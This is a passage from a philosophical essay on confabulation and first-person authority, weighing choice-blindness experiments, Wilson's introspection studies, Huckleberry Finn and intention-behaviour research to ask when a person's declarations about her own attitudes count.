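It could also explain why people are more willing to invent reasons for themselves than for others. Keeling admits that nobody has tested this directly, though some findings suggest it. When people described a quarrel, they gave more reasons for their own behaviour than an observer did for the same behaviour. When pairs of people took a test, they were more likely to think that the other person's score had affected his opinion of the test than that their own score had affected theirs. Giving people a report of the other person's thoughts barely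 changed this, which counts against the view that people judge themselves differently only because they have more information about themselves.

If Keeling is right, a person's attitudes and her reasons for them are harder to separate than Bortolotti's reply suggests. Someone who says, "Discrimination is wrong, but I have no idea why I think so," has stated her view but left herself open to criticism. This does not support premise 3, because the obligation concerns the reasons for which a person holds an attitude, not every influence on it. It did not require the shoppers to know about the position effect. They fell short because they claimed a reason when they had none.

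In her doctoral thesis, *Knowing Our Reasons* (2018), Keeling argues that people find out their reason for a belief by considering what justifies it. This extends Moran's idea of transparency from beliefs to the reasons for them. The method works well when someone holds a belief for what she regards as good reasons, as Maya does when she has read the forecast. It misleads her when she has no reason, because she will probably still think of something that would justify the belief. The shoppers answered as one would expect of people using a sound method in a situation it doesn't suit.

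Keeling treats people's belief that they have this obligation as evidence that they do have it, because otherwise they would all be making the same mistake. This is the weakest step in her argument, since her own theory implies that people systematically make a related mistake about whether they have met the obligation. Parents and teachers might also have taught people to expect reasons from one another, without that expectation having any deeper basis.

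She concedes that self-knowledge may be no more reliable than knowledge of other people. She says she would be happy to accept this, because on theories like Moran's greater reliability is the least important part of a person's special access to her own mind. The concession helps to explain why someone who confabulates need not lose her standing altogether. Nobody would criticise Maya's flatmate for being unable to give Maya's reasons. Maya is expected to give them because the beliefs are hers to hold or give up, and she remains responsible for them even when she answers badly.

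### How experimenters detect confabulation

Psychologists have to understand what a shopper said before they can show that she has confabulated. They have to assume that by "softer" she means softer, that she sincerely thinks her pair is softer, and that she means it as an answer to their question. Donald Davidson argued that interpretation always has to start like this, because an interpreter can work out in detail what people think or are doing only by presuming that their statements about their own attitudes are mostly true.

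In *Challenges to Interpretation*, Balsvik (2017) argues against the sceptics that the discovery of confabulation can't refute the presumption that people have first-person authority. He distinguishes a first approximation, in which an interpreter gives meaning to what people say and do, from a refined interpretation, which explains their behaviour by its mental causes. The interpreter presumes first-person authority in making the first approximation. In refining it, he can use psychological theory and conclude that some of their beliefs are seriously mistaken. But nobody can identify a confabulation without a first approximation, so identifying one depends on the presumption.

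The essay experiments illustrate his point. Carruthers can say that the students misreport their opinion of the fees only because he thinks he knows their real opinion. The experimenters either measured it in a survey some weeks earlier or assumed that these students thought what most students like them think. When they used a survey, they relied on the students' own earlier statements about their attitudes to show that the later ones were wrong.

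This makes it difficult to use such experiments to argue that people's statements about their attitudes are worthless. But Carruthers does not argue this, and the general reliability he accepts may be all the experimenters need. People can also end up rejecting much of a presumption they had to start from, since needing it at first does not make it true. A historian may have to trust a chronicle at first, then find that its dates contradict one another and conclude that she can rely on it for names but not for dates.

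The presumption also doesn't extend to causes. To interpret the shopper, the experimenters have to take her word for what she thinks of the stockings, but not for what caused her choice, and Nisbett and Wilson did not accept her account of the cause. The Davidsonian reply therefore justifies presuming that ordinary avowals are true, though evidence can overturn that presumption in particular cases. It doesn't justify the same presumption for Maya's remark about stress, or explain why her one-hour limit should bind anybody.

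### Declarations and the causes they assume

Bortolotti also describes a company director who hired Tim instead of Arya. The director says Tim was more confident in his interview and had more relevant experience. In fact, Arya performed just as well and had as much experience, and an implicit bias against candidates like her caused the decision. If the director is sincere, she has confabulated about a much more important choice than one between stockings.

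Suppose that she also announces, "In this company we hire on experience and performance." This states a policy, and she can adopt it or a different one whether or not she is right about why she hired Tim. Her colleagues can even use the policy to criticise her decision to hire him. If her mistake about her reasons had cancelled the policy, they could not accuse her of breaking her own rule.

But if she says, "We'll go on hiring on experience and performance, as we did with Tim," she is also making a false claim about the past. Her colleagues can hold her to the policy and reject the claim. If she says, "I stand by my choice of Tim because he was the more experienced," she is relying on a false comparison between the candidates. Once she learns the truth, she can withdraw her support for the choice or find a better reason for it, but she can't honestly keep giving this one.

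"I treat all candidates alike" is harder to classify, because it may express a commitment or describe how she makes decisions. As a description, it is a claim about what causes her decisions, so evidence of bias counts directly against it, and her endorsing equal treatment doesn't make it true. Maya's statement "I don't let my phone run my evenings" is ambiguous in the same way.

| Declaration | What it assumes about causes | If the assumption is false |
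|---|---|---|
| "An hour a day from now on" | Nothing | The commitment stands |
| "We hire on experience and performance", as a policy | Nothing | The policy stands, and past decisions may have broken it |
| "I'm quitting because my phone makes me anxious" | The phone causes the anxiety | The commitment stands until she gives it up, but she has lost that reason for it |
| "I'll deal with the stress, and then I'll scroll less" | Stress causes the scrolling | The intention is real, but the plan may not work |
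| "I'll go on hiring fairly, as I always have" | Bias did not affect past decisions | The commitment stands, but there is no fair record to continue |
| "I treat all candidates alike", as a description | Bias does not affect her decisions | The statement is false |

A commitment may be hard to keep without some knowledge of what causes the behaviour, even if the commitment itself assumes nothing about causes. Maya can commit to limiting her scrolling to an hour a day while believing that stress causes it. If the real cause is a feed that reloads itself, she may spend a month on breathing exercises and still be awake at one in the morning. De Bruin and Strijbos think it highly implausible that someone could be systematically wrong about the causes of her decisions and still reliably live up to what she says about herself. Maya's mistake doesn't cancel her commitment, but it gives her friends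 less reason to expect her to keep it.

The director's case is more serious if she refuses to learn from it. Bortolotti imagines that she hears about implicit bias at a training workshop but can't accept that it applies to her, because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian. She may still sincerely endorse equal treatment and, as director, have the power to make it company policy. But her colleagues would be unwise to let her judge whether she is following it. They could ask her to score applications without seeing the names, and if she means what she says, she has good reason to agree.

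## Can a declaration itself be manufactured or mistaken?

The director who hired Tim may have misjudged her own fairness, but she announced the hiring policy herself. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have got people to defend opinions they had never expressed. In their first such experiment, in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes presented the other face as their choice. Many people did not notice, and explained why they had picked it. The researchers call this choice blindness. Later experiments are more relevant to declarations because the swapped answers were moral and political opinions.

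### A slip of paper on a clipboard

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes a survey of 160 volunteers approached in a park. Each volunteer rated twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. The others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to combat crime and terrorism.

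Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered a second set that meant the opposite. When a volunteer folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. The experimenter then asked her to turn back and read three of her answers aloud. Her ratings were unchanged, but two of the three statements now meant the opposite. If she had firmly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail, she now seemed to have firmly agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter repeated the opinion to make sure she understood it, then asked her to explain it.

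The volunteers corrected 47 per cent of the reversed answers, including a few that they said only afterwards had seemed wrong. They accepted the rest, and 69 per cent of the volunteers accepted at least one. Three raters judged the transcripts without knowing the volunteers' original answers. By their unanimous verdict, 53 per cent of the volunteers had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

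These people were not simply indifferent. The average accepted reversal moved an opinion by 4.4 points on the scale, and they left nearly a third of the reversed answers at the extreme ends uncorrected. Volunteers who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals, but politically active volunteers spotted reversals on current issues more often than reversals on general principles.

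An opinion is arguably not real if its owner will defend the opposite a few minutes later. Hall and colleagues resist this because it would mean that half the Swedish population had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day, but they don't show that this unwelcome conclusion is false. Hall told Scientific American that the result shows how open and flexible people can be, which may be true, although flexible people usually know when they have changed their minds.

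A defender of first-person authority can reply that the volunteers' first mistake, like that of the students in the busing study, was about their past answers. The experimenter then asked them to explain the answer they thought they had given, not to reconsider the issue. On Moran's theory, a person who treats her earlier answer as a settled fact about herself and looks for reasons to support it is not making up her mind, so the accepted reversals would not be avowals.

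This reply is reasonable, but a listener would find it hard to use. The raters guessed each speaker's rating from the explanation. Their guesses correlated at .59 with the real ratings for unchanged statements, and at .71 with the reversed ratings for changed ones. Judged by their arguments alone, people defended the planted opinions as clearly as their own.

### The following week

Hall and colleagues told the volunteers about the trick straight away, so they could not test whether the reversed opinions would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. They ran the experiment twice, with 140 people and then with 232. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with twelve political statements, such as that the state should take over schools from local authorities.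 The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of them moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants had to read out and confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.

People again accepted about half of the false answers. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. Their ratings hardly changed for answers the tablet had not altered. For altered answers, including those people had corrected, ratings shifted in the false direction by 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes, and after a week the shift was roughly 5 to 7 points. Most of this shift came from the accepted answers. A week later, 41 per cent of these in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from where they had started, compared with 12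 and 17 per cent of unaltered answers.

These people had seen a false record of their own opinion once, without anyone trying to persuade them of anything, and had then gone back to their usual friends and newspapers. The effect does not always last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used faces, and according to Strandberg and colleagues, preferences shifted at first but not a week later.

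Strandberg and colleagues think that defending a false answer strengthens its effect on people's opinions. When people accepted a false answer, their opinions moved about ten points further if they had explained it than if they had only confirmed it. But this comparison leaves out everyone who corrected the tablet, and people who had to explain their answers corrected it somewhat more often. Those who still accepted a false answer may have held their original opinion less firmly. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, the difference between the two groups was only about three points, which could be due to chance. Talking for longer in defence of an accepted answer made no difference. The experiments therefore give better evidence that a false answer can change what people think than that defending it adds to the change.

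Declarations seem to help shape the mind, even though people will apparently stand behind whatever a tablet attributes to them. Believing that they had taken a position still made a difference a week later, which it should not have done if taking a position were an empty gesture. This fits McGeer's comparison with a driver. She says that a person has "maker's knowledge" of her own attitudes.

In Lund, though, the experimenters helped create the opinions that participants expressed. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants inferred their opinions from what they thought they had said, much as Carruthers believes people always do. Explaining an answer would then give them more evidence of the same kind. The researchers also mention that speaking up for an opinion may work as a public commitment or give people a sense of owning it, but their design can't separate these possibilities.

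Telling the participants the truth would distinguish these possibilities. A participant whose opinion rested only on a false record should then give it up, while one who had found reasons she accepts might keep it. The researchers revealed the trick at the end, but they do not report asking participants afterwards what they thought of the schools.

Suppose Maya writes her limit, "1 hour a day", on the fridge, and her flatmate changes the 1 to a 2 as a joke. On Friday a friend asks about the limit, and Maya glances at the fridge and says, "Two hours, because I need time to talk to my sister." When her flatmate owns up, Maya can say that she never meant two hours and go back to one without giving up a commitment. Or she can decide that her sister is a good reason for two hours, in which case two hours becomes her limit, even though it began as a joke. Her answer on Friday did not settle which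 limit she has, because she thought she was repeating a decision that she had never made.

### Cats, Monet and couples

In Timothy Wilson's experiments, people were asked to think about why they liked something before choosing it, as a careful person might do anyway, and nobody tampered with their answers. For *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 students, all women. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their degree subject and career plans. They all rated the posters and then picked one to keep while the experimenter was out of the room.

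Of the 21 students who had written about their studies, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had analysed their reasons. About three weeks later, a researcher telephoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, although both groups had rated their chosen posters equally highly on the day.

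Wilson and colleagues think that people can easily say what is good about a joke but not what is good about a Monet. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but nearly as many reasons for disliking the paintings as for liking them. They then adopted the opinion that their reasons supported. Over the next few weeks they presumably forgot the reasons, and their usual taste came back.

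This explanation is plausible but does not fit all the results. If it were right, students who analysed their reasons and still chose a painting should have been as happy with it as anyone else, but on average they were less happy. The researchers reached only six of the students who analysed their reasons and took a humorous poster, too few for firm conclusions. The effect was also clearest among students who had taken few art courses.

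The same laboratory had found something similar with other choices. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) report that students who analysed their feelings about strawberry jams agreed less with experts than students who did not. A second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, also compared their preferences with expert opinion. But someone who disagrees with a jam expert hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The poster study is better in this respect because it measured the students' own later satisfaction.

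Wilson and colleagues stress that they are not criticising introspection in general. Other studies had found that people who attend to a feeling without trying to explain it do not distort it in this way. Giving reasons is also harmless if the reasons that come easily to mind agree with the feeling, as they probably do for people's feelings about can openers.

The philosopher Krista Lawlor used studies like these to argue against Moran in a 2003 paper on what she calls elusive reasons. Bortolotti sets out Lawlor's argument roughly as follows.

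If giving reasons for an attitude helps give a person authority over it, people who have had the chance to give their reasons should have that authority.

Premise 2: People who have had this chance systematically fail to show such authority.

Conclusion: Giving reasons for an attitude does not help to give a person authority over it.

Lawlor supports premise 2 with experiments on dating couples. In 1980, Seligman, Fazio and Zanna asked some people to complete sentences beginning "I date X because" and others to complete ones beginning "I date X in order to". The second wording prompts practical answers, such as having someone to go out with. Those who completed it rated their feelings for their partner lower and were less inclined to expect marriage. They had given their own reasons, but did not realise that the wording had influenced them. In another study, people who had analysed their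 relationship predicted its future less accurately than people who had not. Lawlor concludes that such people lack authority because their reported attitudes are unstable and don't match how they go on to treat their partners.

Here too, Bortolotti blames bad reasoning. These people ignored most of what they knew about their partners and relied on the few facts that the questions had brought to mind. But they still authored their attitudes, and she denies that they lacked authority. She cites the philosopher Luca Ferrero's point that a person can know she has an attitude even if it doesn't last. To show that these people lacked authority, Lawlor would have to show that they did not believe what they said when they said it.

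Bortolotti's reply succeeds for statements about the present. The students who analysed their reasons and chose a humorous poster had rated it above 8 out of 9 on average, and there is little reason to doubt that they liked it when they said so. The reply is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on another person's statement. If a woman says, after an awkward interview, that she doesn't see her relationship lasting, her partner also wants to know whether she will keep believing it, so he might do well to ask her again at the weekend.

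Lawlor (2008), in *Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes*, argues that knowing what one believes sometimes takes effort, and that a person may have to interpret herself by looking for the beliefs that are causing her thoughts and behaviour. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a young woman, Katherine, who hears the words "have another" in her head while watching her son sleep. She can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or the answer to something she has been thinking about for weeks. If they are an answer, it does not feel decisive.

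Moran could say that Katherine should stop wondering about the words and think about whether to have another child. That would settle what she intends, but it might not tell her whether she wants one. A decision that ignores what she wants could make her and her family unhappy. Still, if she tells her husband, "Let's have another," he can take that as her decision. Lawlor's argument gives Katherine a good reason to learn more about herself before she speaks, but it doesn't show that she can't speak for herself until she has.

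### Huckleberry Finn

The faults discussed so far lie in how people arrived at what they said. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses a boy who reflects sincerely and reaches a clear conclusion, but would do something terrible if he acted on it.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is stealing from the owner. When Jim talks about freeing his wife and children, Huck feels so guilty that he promises his conscience he will go ashore and turn Jim in. He feels better at once. As he paddles off, Jim calls out that Huck is the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Soon afterwards, two armed men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth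 but can't, and says that the man is white.

Huck thinks he has failed out of weakness, and says he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit". Jonathan Bennett, who made the episode famous among philosophers in 1974, read it as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and a bad morality. Arpaly thinks this gives Huck too little credit. On her reading, his time on the raft has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. He is responding to the fact that makes it wrong to betray Jim, so he acts for a good moral reason, even though he doesn't know it is one, and deserves praise.

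If Arpaly is right, Huck is wrong about why he lied to the two men, and his remark about the rabbit is a false causal report. But he was right about what he intended when he made his earlier promise to his conscience, since he meant it and was paddling ashore to carry it out. The intention was deplorable, and anyone who cared about Huck or Jim would have hoped that he would fail.

Huck's case is awkward for theories that say a person's reflective judgement always represents where she stands. His considered view favours the slave hunters, but most readers would say that the part of him he condemns is the better part. A defender of declarations can reply that Huck has the authority to settle what he intends but not what is right. A listener who accepts that Huck intends to betray Jim has no duty to help him do it, and has strong reason to talk him out of it.

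The reply is convincing, but it also shows how limited this authority is. Huck's declaration does not establish that he will do what he says, that he would be right to do it, or that the declaration reflects everything he cares about.

Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter to tell Jim's owner where Jim is. He then remembers their days and nights on the raft, tears the letter up and says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell." This second declaration commits him to helping Jim and expresses what he cares about far better than the first did. Yet he still believes he is doing wrong. He stands behind his decision without approving of it, much as Frankfurt's resigned person stands behind a desire.

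### Doubts about reflection

Huck might just have been unlucky in his upbringing, but Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that the problem is general, and that philosophers expect far too much of reflection. A person checking whether she should trust a belief or a desire uses mental processes that can go wrong just like the ones that produced it. If she can't rely on a thought until she has checked it, she can't rely on the check until she has checked that too, and so on without end. Kornblith also cites psychological research suggesting that reflection often makes people more confident in what they already thought without making them more accurate.

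His argument is strong against the view that a declaration deserves trust because the person has reflected on it and approved it. The volunteers in the park reflected on the planted opinions, and many of them argued well for the wrong side. The argument also counts against Korsgaard's test of reflective endorsement, since Huck seems to have an excellent reason to protect Jim but rejects it on reflection.

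But agential authority doesn't depend on reflection being reliable. Whether Maya settles on an hour a day after a week of thought or in a few seconds, she has made the decision and has to answer for it. Her friends may think the quick decision is less likely to be a good one, and Kornblith would add that the slow one may not be much better.

John Doris raises a different worry in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). He uses the term "defeaters" for causes of behaviour that a person would not accept as reasons for it if she knew about them. The right-hand position of the stockings is an example, since no shopper would call it a good reason for choosing a pair. The experiments suggest that defeaters are common and hard to detect. If people act as agents only when they reflect accurately and no defeater is at work, then nobody could be confident on any given occasion that a person was acting as an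 agent.

Doris still thinks that people are agents, but he doesn't think agency requires accurate reflection. In his view, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values. They often work out what those values are in conversation with others, and he thinks the explanations they give one another can help them do this even when the explanations are inaccurate. He is therefore more hopeful about what people say about themselves than his argument about defeaters might suggest.

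Someone could still use defeaters against declarations. Suppose Maya decided on her one-hour limit shortly after seeing an advertisement for a box that locks phones away. She has forgotten the advertisement and would be embarrassed to learn that it had influenced her. The philosopher Constantine Sandis separates the considerations on which a person acts, which are supposed facts about the world, from features of her psychology, such as repressed wishes, that may also move her. He grants that people sometimes make up such considerations after the event. But if Maya decided on an hour because she wants to sleep properly, the advertisement may explain why she thought about a limit on Tuesday without being the consideration on which she decided. She can learn about its influence and still want to sleep properly.

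Her position would be different if she discounted the hidden cause and found no other reason for her commitment. A man who swears loyalty to a movement under hypnosis, and can find nothing in its favour when he wakes, has good grounds for denying that he ever committed himself to it.

### Taking it back and changing one's mind

The man who was under hypnosis can take back what he said, but the student who chose the cat poster can't take back her choice. She can give the poster away and wish she had taken the Monet, but she did choose it, and now she can only change her mind. This gives us a way to tell a void declaration from an unwise one. If a speaker learns what went wrong and can fairly say, "That was never my decision," her declaration is void. If she can fairly say only "I decided badly," the declaration was hers, and she may have to apologise to people who relied on it.

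Contract law makes a similar distinction. A court may set aside a signature if somebody switched the pages before the buyer signed, but it will not usually release a buyer from a contract just for paying too much.

By this test, the fridge joke voids what Maya said on Friday, and the reversed statements void what the volunteers said in the park. Maya and the volunteers defended those positions only because they falsely believed they had already taken them. Hasty reasons, a one-sided view of the evidence, ignorance of one's own desires and a bad upbringing don't void a declaration. Huck could not truthfully deny that he had meant to turn Jim in, but he could say that his intention was wrong, though he never says this in the novel.

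The dating couples are a borderline case, because an experimenter chose the wording that steered them. But they supplied the reasons themselves and knew what they were saying. If a woman breaks off her engagement after such an interview, the engagement is over even if her reasons were poor, and she would need her fiancé's agreement to restore it.

The opinions of the participants in Lund are harder to judge after a week has passed. When a participant rated the statement about schools for the last time, she saw no false answer. She read the statement and said what she thought, so she can't easily claim that the opinion was never hers. Yet she might not have held it if a tablet hadn't misled her, a week earlier, about what she thought then. A listener who knows this shouldn't dismiss her opinion or assume that her original answer is still true. He can tell her about the tablet and ask her again.

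## Must a person live up to a declaration for it to count?

A listener who has asked the Lund participant a second time can also wait and see what she does. If she votes for parties that want the state to run the schools, and argues for that policy at work, he will probably stop caring that a doctored tablet gave her the idea. If nothing she does fits the opinion, he will stop taking her word for it. Victoria McGeer bases her theory of first-person authority on reactions like these. In her view, people have authority over what they say about themselves because they can make it true.

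### McGeer's case against relying on deliberation

McGeer starts from the fact that people depend on one another's word. Maya's friends can plan around her one-hour limit only if she treats it as something to live up to. Speakers therefore learn to hold themselves responsible for what they say about their own minds, just as others already hold them responsible. If Maya's actions don't match her words, she can retract what she said, apologise, explain, offer an excuse or change her behaviour. A single mismatch doesn't take away her authority, which consists in being able to make such repairs and knowing which one the situation calls for.

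Moran also bases authority on agency, but McGeer calls him a "deliberative purist" because he thinks that deliberation normally leaves a person nothing further to do. She accepts this for judgements but argues that a belief or desire is a complex set of dispositions to think, speak, feel and act, many of which a judgement may leave unchanged. For example, a trainee pilot knows that her sense of balance can mislead her in some conditions and that she should follow her instruments. Under stress she may follow her gut anyway, so she is wise to fly with a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot. Moran classes training, mental discipline and friends' help, along with drugs, as ways of producing an attitude in oneself. He says such an attitude is "inflicted on me, even if I am the one inflicting it".

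McGeer's main example of someone who needs this kind of help is Farebrother, a vicar in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He secretly loves Mary Garth, but he has pleaded with her on behalf of Fred Vincy, a charming and weak-willed young man who also loves her. Mary will have Fred only if he reforms. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to say nothing and let Fred ruin his chances. Instead he tells Fred about the temptation, partly to warn him and partly because he can think of no better way to hold himself to his earlier intention. McGeer finds this admirable, and denies that Farebrother's need to do it shows anything wrong with him as an agent.

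Bulstrode, a banker in the same novel, has no trouble acting on his conclusions. He is certain that God has chosen him as an instrument, and he reasons his way into profiting from stolen goods and eventually into something close to murder. He never notices that his reasoning serves his need to be important. McGeer concludes that self-deception can enable a person to deliberate fluently and act at once on the result.

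Neither character refutes Moran. Farebrother's confession supports a resolution he has already made, as nicotine patches do for Moran's smoker. Moran could also reply that ambition, rather than his reasons, determines what Bulstrode believes. But this wouldn't help Bulstrode, who thinks he is following his reasons. McGeer makes a better point about what people should aim at. She grants that spontaneous agreement between judgement and attitude might be the best condition, but thinks people who strive for it are likely to rationalise. She recommends an ideal she calls "rational agonism", in which a person expects to struggle with herself and plans for it.

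Such planning does not protect against a bad resolution. McGeer considers soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison who felt revulsion at torturing prisoners and may have treated the feeling as a weakness to work around. She replies that they went wrong when they decided what to do, not when they regulated themselves. Her reply is fair, but it means self-regulation would have served Huckleberry Finn's first promise as well as his second. If he had managed his sympathy for Jim better, he would have turned Jim in.

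### Mindreading and mindshaping

Strijbos and de Bruin use McGeer's theory to reconsider confabulation. They begin by asking what people do when they attribute beliefs, wishes and motives to one another. Many philosophers and psychologists have treated this as mindreading, or working out which mental states caused someone's behaviour in order to explain or predict it. On this view, Maya's remark about stress succeeds if it correctly identifies the cause of her scrolling.

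People also attribute mental states to influence behaviour, which philosophers call mindshaping. A father who tells his daughter, "You didn't want to hurt him, you wanted a turn," may be guessing at her motive. He is also teaching her what to want from other children and how to ask for it. His remark succeeds as mindshaping if she starts asking for turns. Strijbos and de Bruin think people shape their own minds in a similar way. When Maya says, "I'm someone who goes to bed early," she may be describing her habits, but she also gives herself and her friends a standard for her behaviour tomorrow night.

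In their later paper, de Bruin and Strijbos distinguish two ways of closing a gap between words and deeds. A person can change her conduct to fit what she has said about herself (upward self-regulation) or change what she says to fit her conduct (downward self-regulation). If Maya says she goes to bed early and her flatmate points out that it is usually one o'clock, Maya can start going to bed at eleven or admit that she is a night owl.

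On this account, authority comes in degrees and varies with the subject and the circumstances. Friends may trust what a man says about his feelings except when he is drunk or trying to impress somebody. Nobody has to be perfectly consistent, and de Bruin and Strijbos suggest that a person who can always explain away the gap between her words and deeds arouses suspicion. They look for a willingness to accept correction and admit mistakes.

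De Bruin and Strijbos illustrate the lack of these qualities with a patient whom the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described in 1995. Mrs. M. had lost all movement on her left side after a stroke, but insisted that she could use both hands. When Ramachandran asked her to point at a student with her left hand, she did nothing, and explained that she hadn't wanted to. She was lucid about most other things. De Bruin and Strijbos think that her inability to deal with the mismatch between her words and her actions damaged her authority more than the mismatch itself did. They think she lost authority only on the subject of her left arm.

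The shoppers who overlooked the effect of position may have been in a much better situation. Nisbett and Wilson showed that these shoppers were unaware of a gap between their explanations and their behaviour, but didn't test whether they could close it. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that shoppers who accepted the finding and then repeated the experiment would cite position, which would be downward self-regulation. This is only a prediction, and people can be hard to convince. In one choice blindness study, 85 per cent of those who had missed every swap believed they would notice one in a similar experiment, and some doubted the researchers' account even after being told about the swaps. De Bruin and Strijbos think a video would persuade them.

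Downward self-regulation, or changing one's words to match one's conduct, works differently for commitments than for self-descriptions, a difference de Bruin and Strijbos don't develop. If Maya stops calling herself an early sleeper, she corrects a description. If she raises her limit after overrunning it, her words match her conduct again, but she has still breached her commitment. Someone who always adjusted her words this way would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't be committed to anything.

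### What Josephine gains

De Bruin and Strijbos imagine a shopper, Josephine, who takes part in an experiment and picks the right-hand pair of stockings because of its position, but attributes her choice to the knitting pattern. From then on she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to friends and on blogs. When she later learns about the position effect, she says she had never thought about stockings before the experiment, but noticed the pattern then and remembered it every time she needed a new pair.

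Josephine has made something true by acting on it, but she has not made her original explanation true. In their 2015 version, Strijbos and de Bruin suggest that she may have been right about her preference from the start, though wrong about where it came from. In 2019 they are more careful, saying that her later actions can't make a false claim about the past true and that she had no authority when she first gave the pattern as her reason. She can earn authority for later statements of the same kind.

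The later version is right. If position determined Josephine's choice, then "I chose this pair for its knit" was false when she said it, and ten years of loyalty to the pattern won't change that. "I like this knit" is harder to assess. She may have liked it as soon as she noticed it, or she may have come to like it because she had said so, as the participants in Lund seem to have come to hold opinions that the tablet gave them. Her later purchases fit both possibilities. But a year on she does like the pattern, and a friend who wants to buy her a present can rely on her word. She also has a reason for her choices that still holds once she learns how the first one came about, though she is no better at explaining her past behaviour.

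Her case suits the theory because a preference is largely a tendency to feel and choose in certain ways, so a record of her choices is good evidence that she has it. A commitment has to count before there is any record. If Maya declares her limit on Monday and breaks it on Tuesday, her friends can complain only because the declaration already counted on Monday. If a commitment had to be kept before it counted, nobody could break a new one. Matching behaviour isn't enough to keep a commitment, either. If Maya stays under an hour a day only because her phone is away for repair all week, she has done nothing to keep her word.

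As McGeer's emphasis on ability suggests, a person who commits herself must already be able to keep track of what she said and to respond when she falls short. She can have this ability and still fail to do what she said she would. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome have severe amnesia, and Strijbos and de Bruin point out that these patients typically keep no journals and don't ask others to help them remember. If such a patient promises to visit tomorrow but will forget the promise within minutes, there is little sense in holding him to it.

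### The parent who works late

Strijbos and de Bruin describe a father who sincerely judges that time with his children matters more than a promotion, but keeps working late. When his wife confronts him, he thinks it through again and reaches the same conclusion. After this happens several times, she stops listening. She wants him to find out what keeps him at the office and do something about it.

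They use the case against Moran, because the parent avows his priorities exactly as Moran's theory requires and nothing changes. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that avowal is enough to govern conduct. But Moran's theory doesn't tell the parent to keep deliberating about his priorities, which he settled the first time. At half past five he has to decide whether to go home, and he may be avoiding that decision by going over his priorities again.

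His wife may believe everything he says about what matters more, but she no longer has any reason to expect him at dinner. He has lost his evidential authority about his own evenings, and she now has more than he does. He still has the standing to commit himself, and he could use it better by committing to something she can check, for example by saying that he will leave work at five on Tuesdays and Thursdays and has told his manager so.

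He could also lower his claim to match his conduct and say, "I suppose I care about the promotion more than I like to admit." That might be honest, and his wife could at least plan around it. But his long hours don't prove it, because he may be afraid of losing his job or bad at leaving a task unfinished. If he infers from his conduct alone that he cares more about work, he may be inventing a motive, as the shoppers did.

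### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and behaviour for about fifty years, mainly by asking people what they intend and checking later what they did. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of .42 over 465 studies. Squaring this figure shows that intentions account for about 18 per cent of the differences in people's behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports almost the same correlation, .41, for exercise alone.

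Some of this reflects habit, since people who already exercise usually intend to continue. When researchers allowed for past behaviour, the correlation fell to .22. So if a listener already knows Maya's record, her stated intention is much less useful for predicting what she will do next week, though it still helps.

Another method is to count the people who intended to do something and didn't. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46 per cent of those who intended to exercise failed to follow through. *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (Jackson, 2023) cites a later review that put the figure at 47.6 per cent. On these figures, someone who says she is going to take up running has only a slightly better than even chance of doing it.

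None of this proves that intentions cause behaviour, because something else, such as having free time, could produce both. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran therefore combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. They measured the effects with *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

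The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but acted on it more than only about 64 per cent. The 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, because some treatments evidently affect behaviour in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they can succeed. Conner and Norman report that in 15 further experiments the treatment barely changed intentions, yet behaviour still changed by 0.20.

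Later reviews of the same kind differ on the size of the effect. A 2012 review of 11 exercise experiments found that a change of 0.45 in intentions accompanied a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. A 2016 review of 25 experiments on exercise and diet found changes of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behaviour. In all three reviews, behaviour changed less than intentions did.

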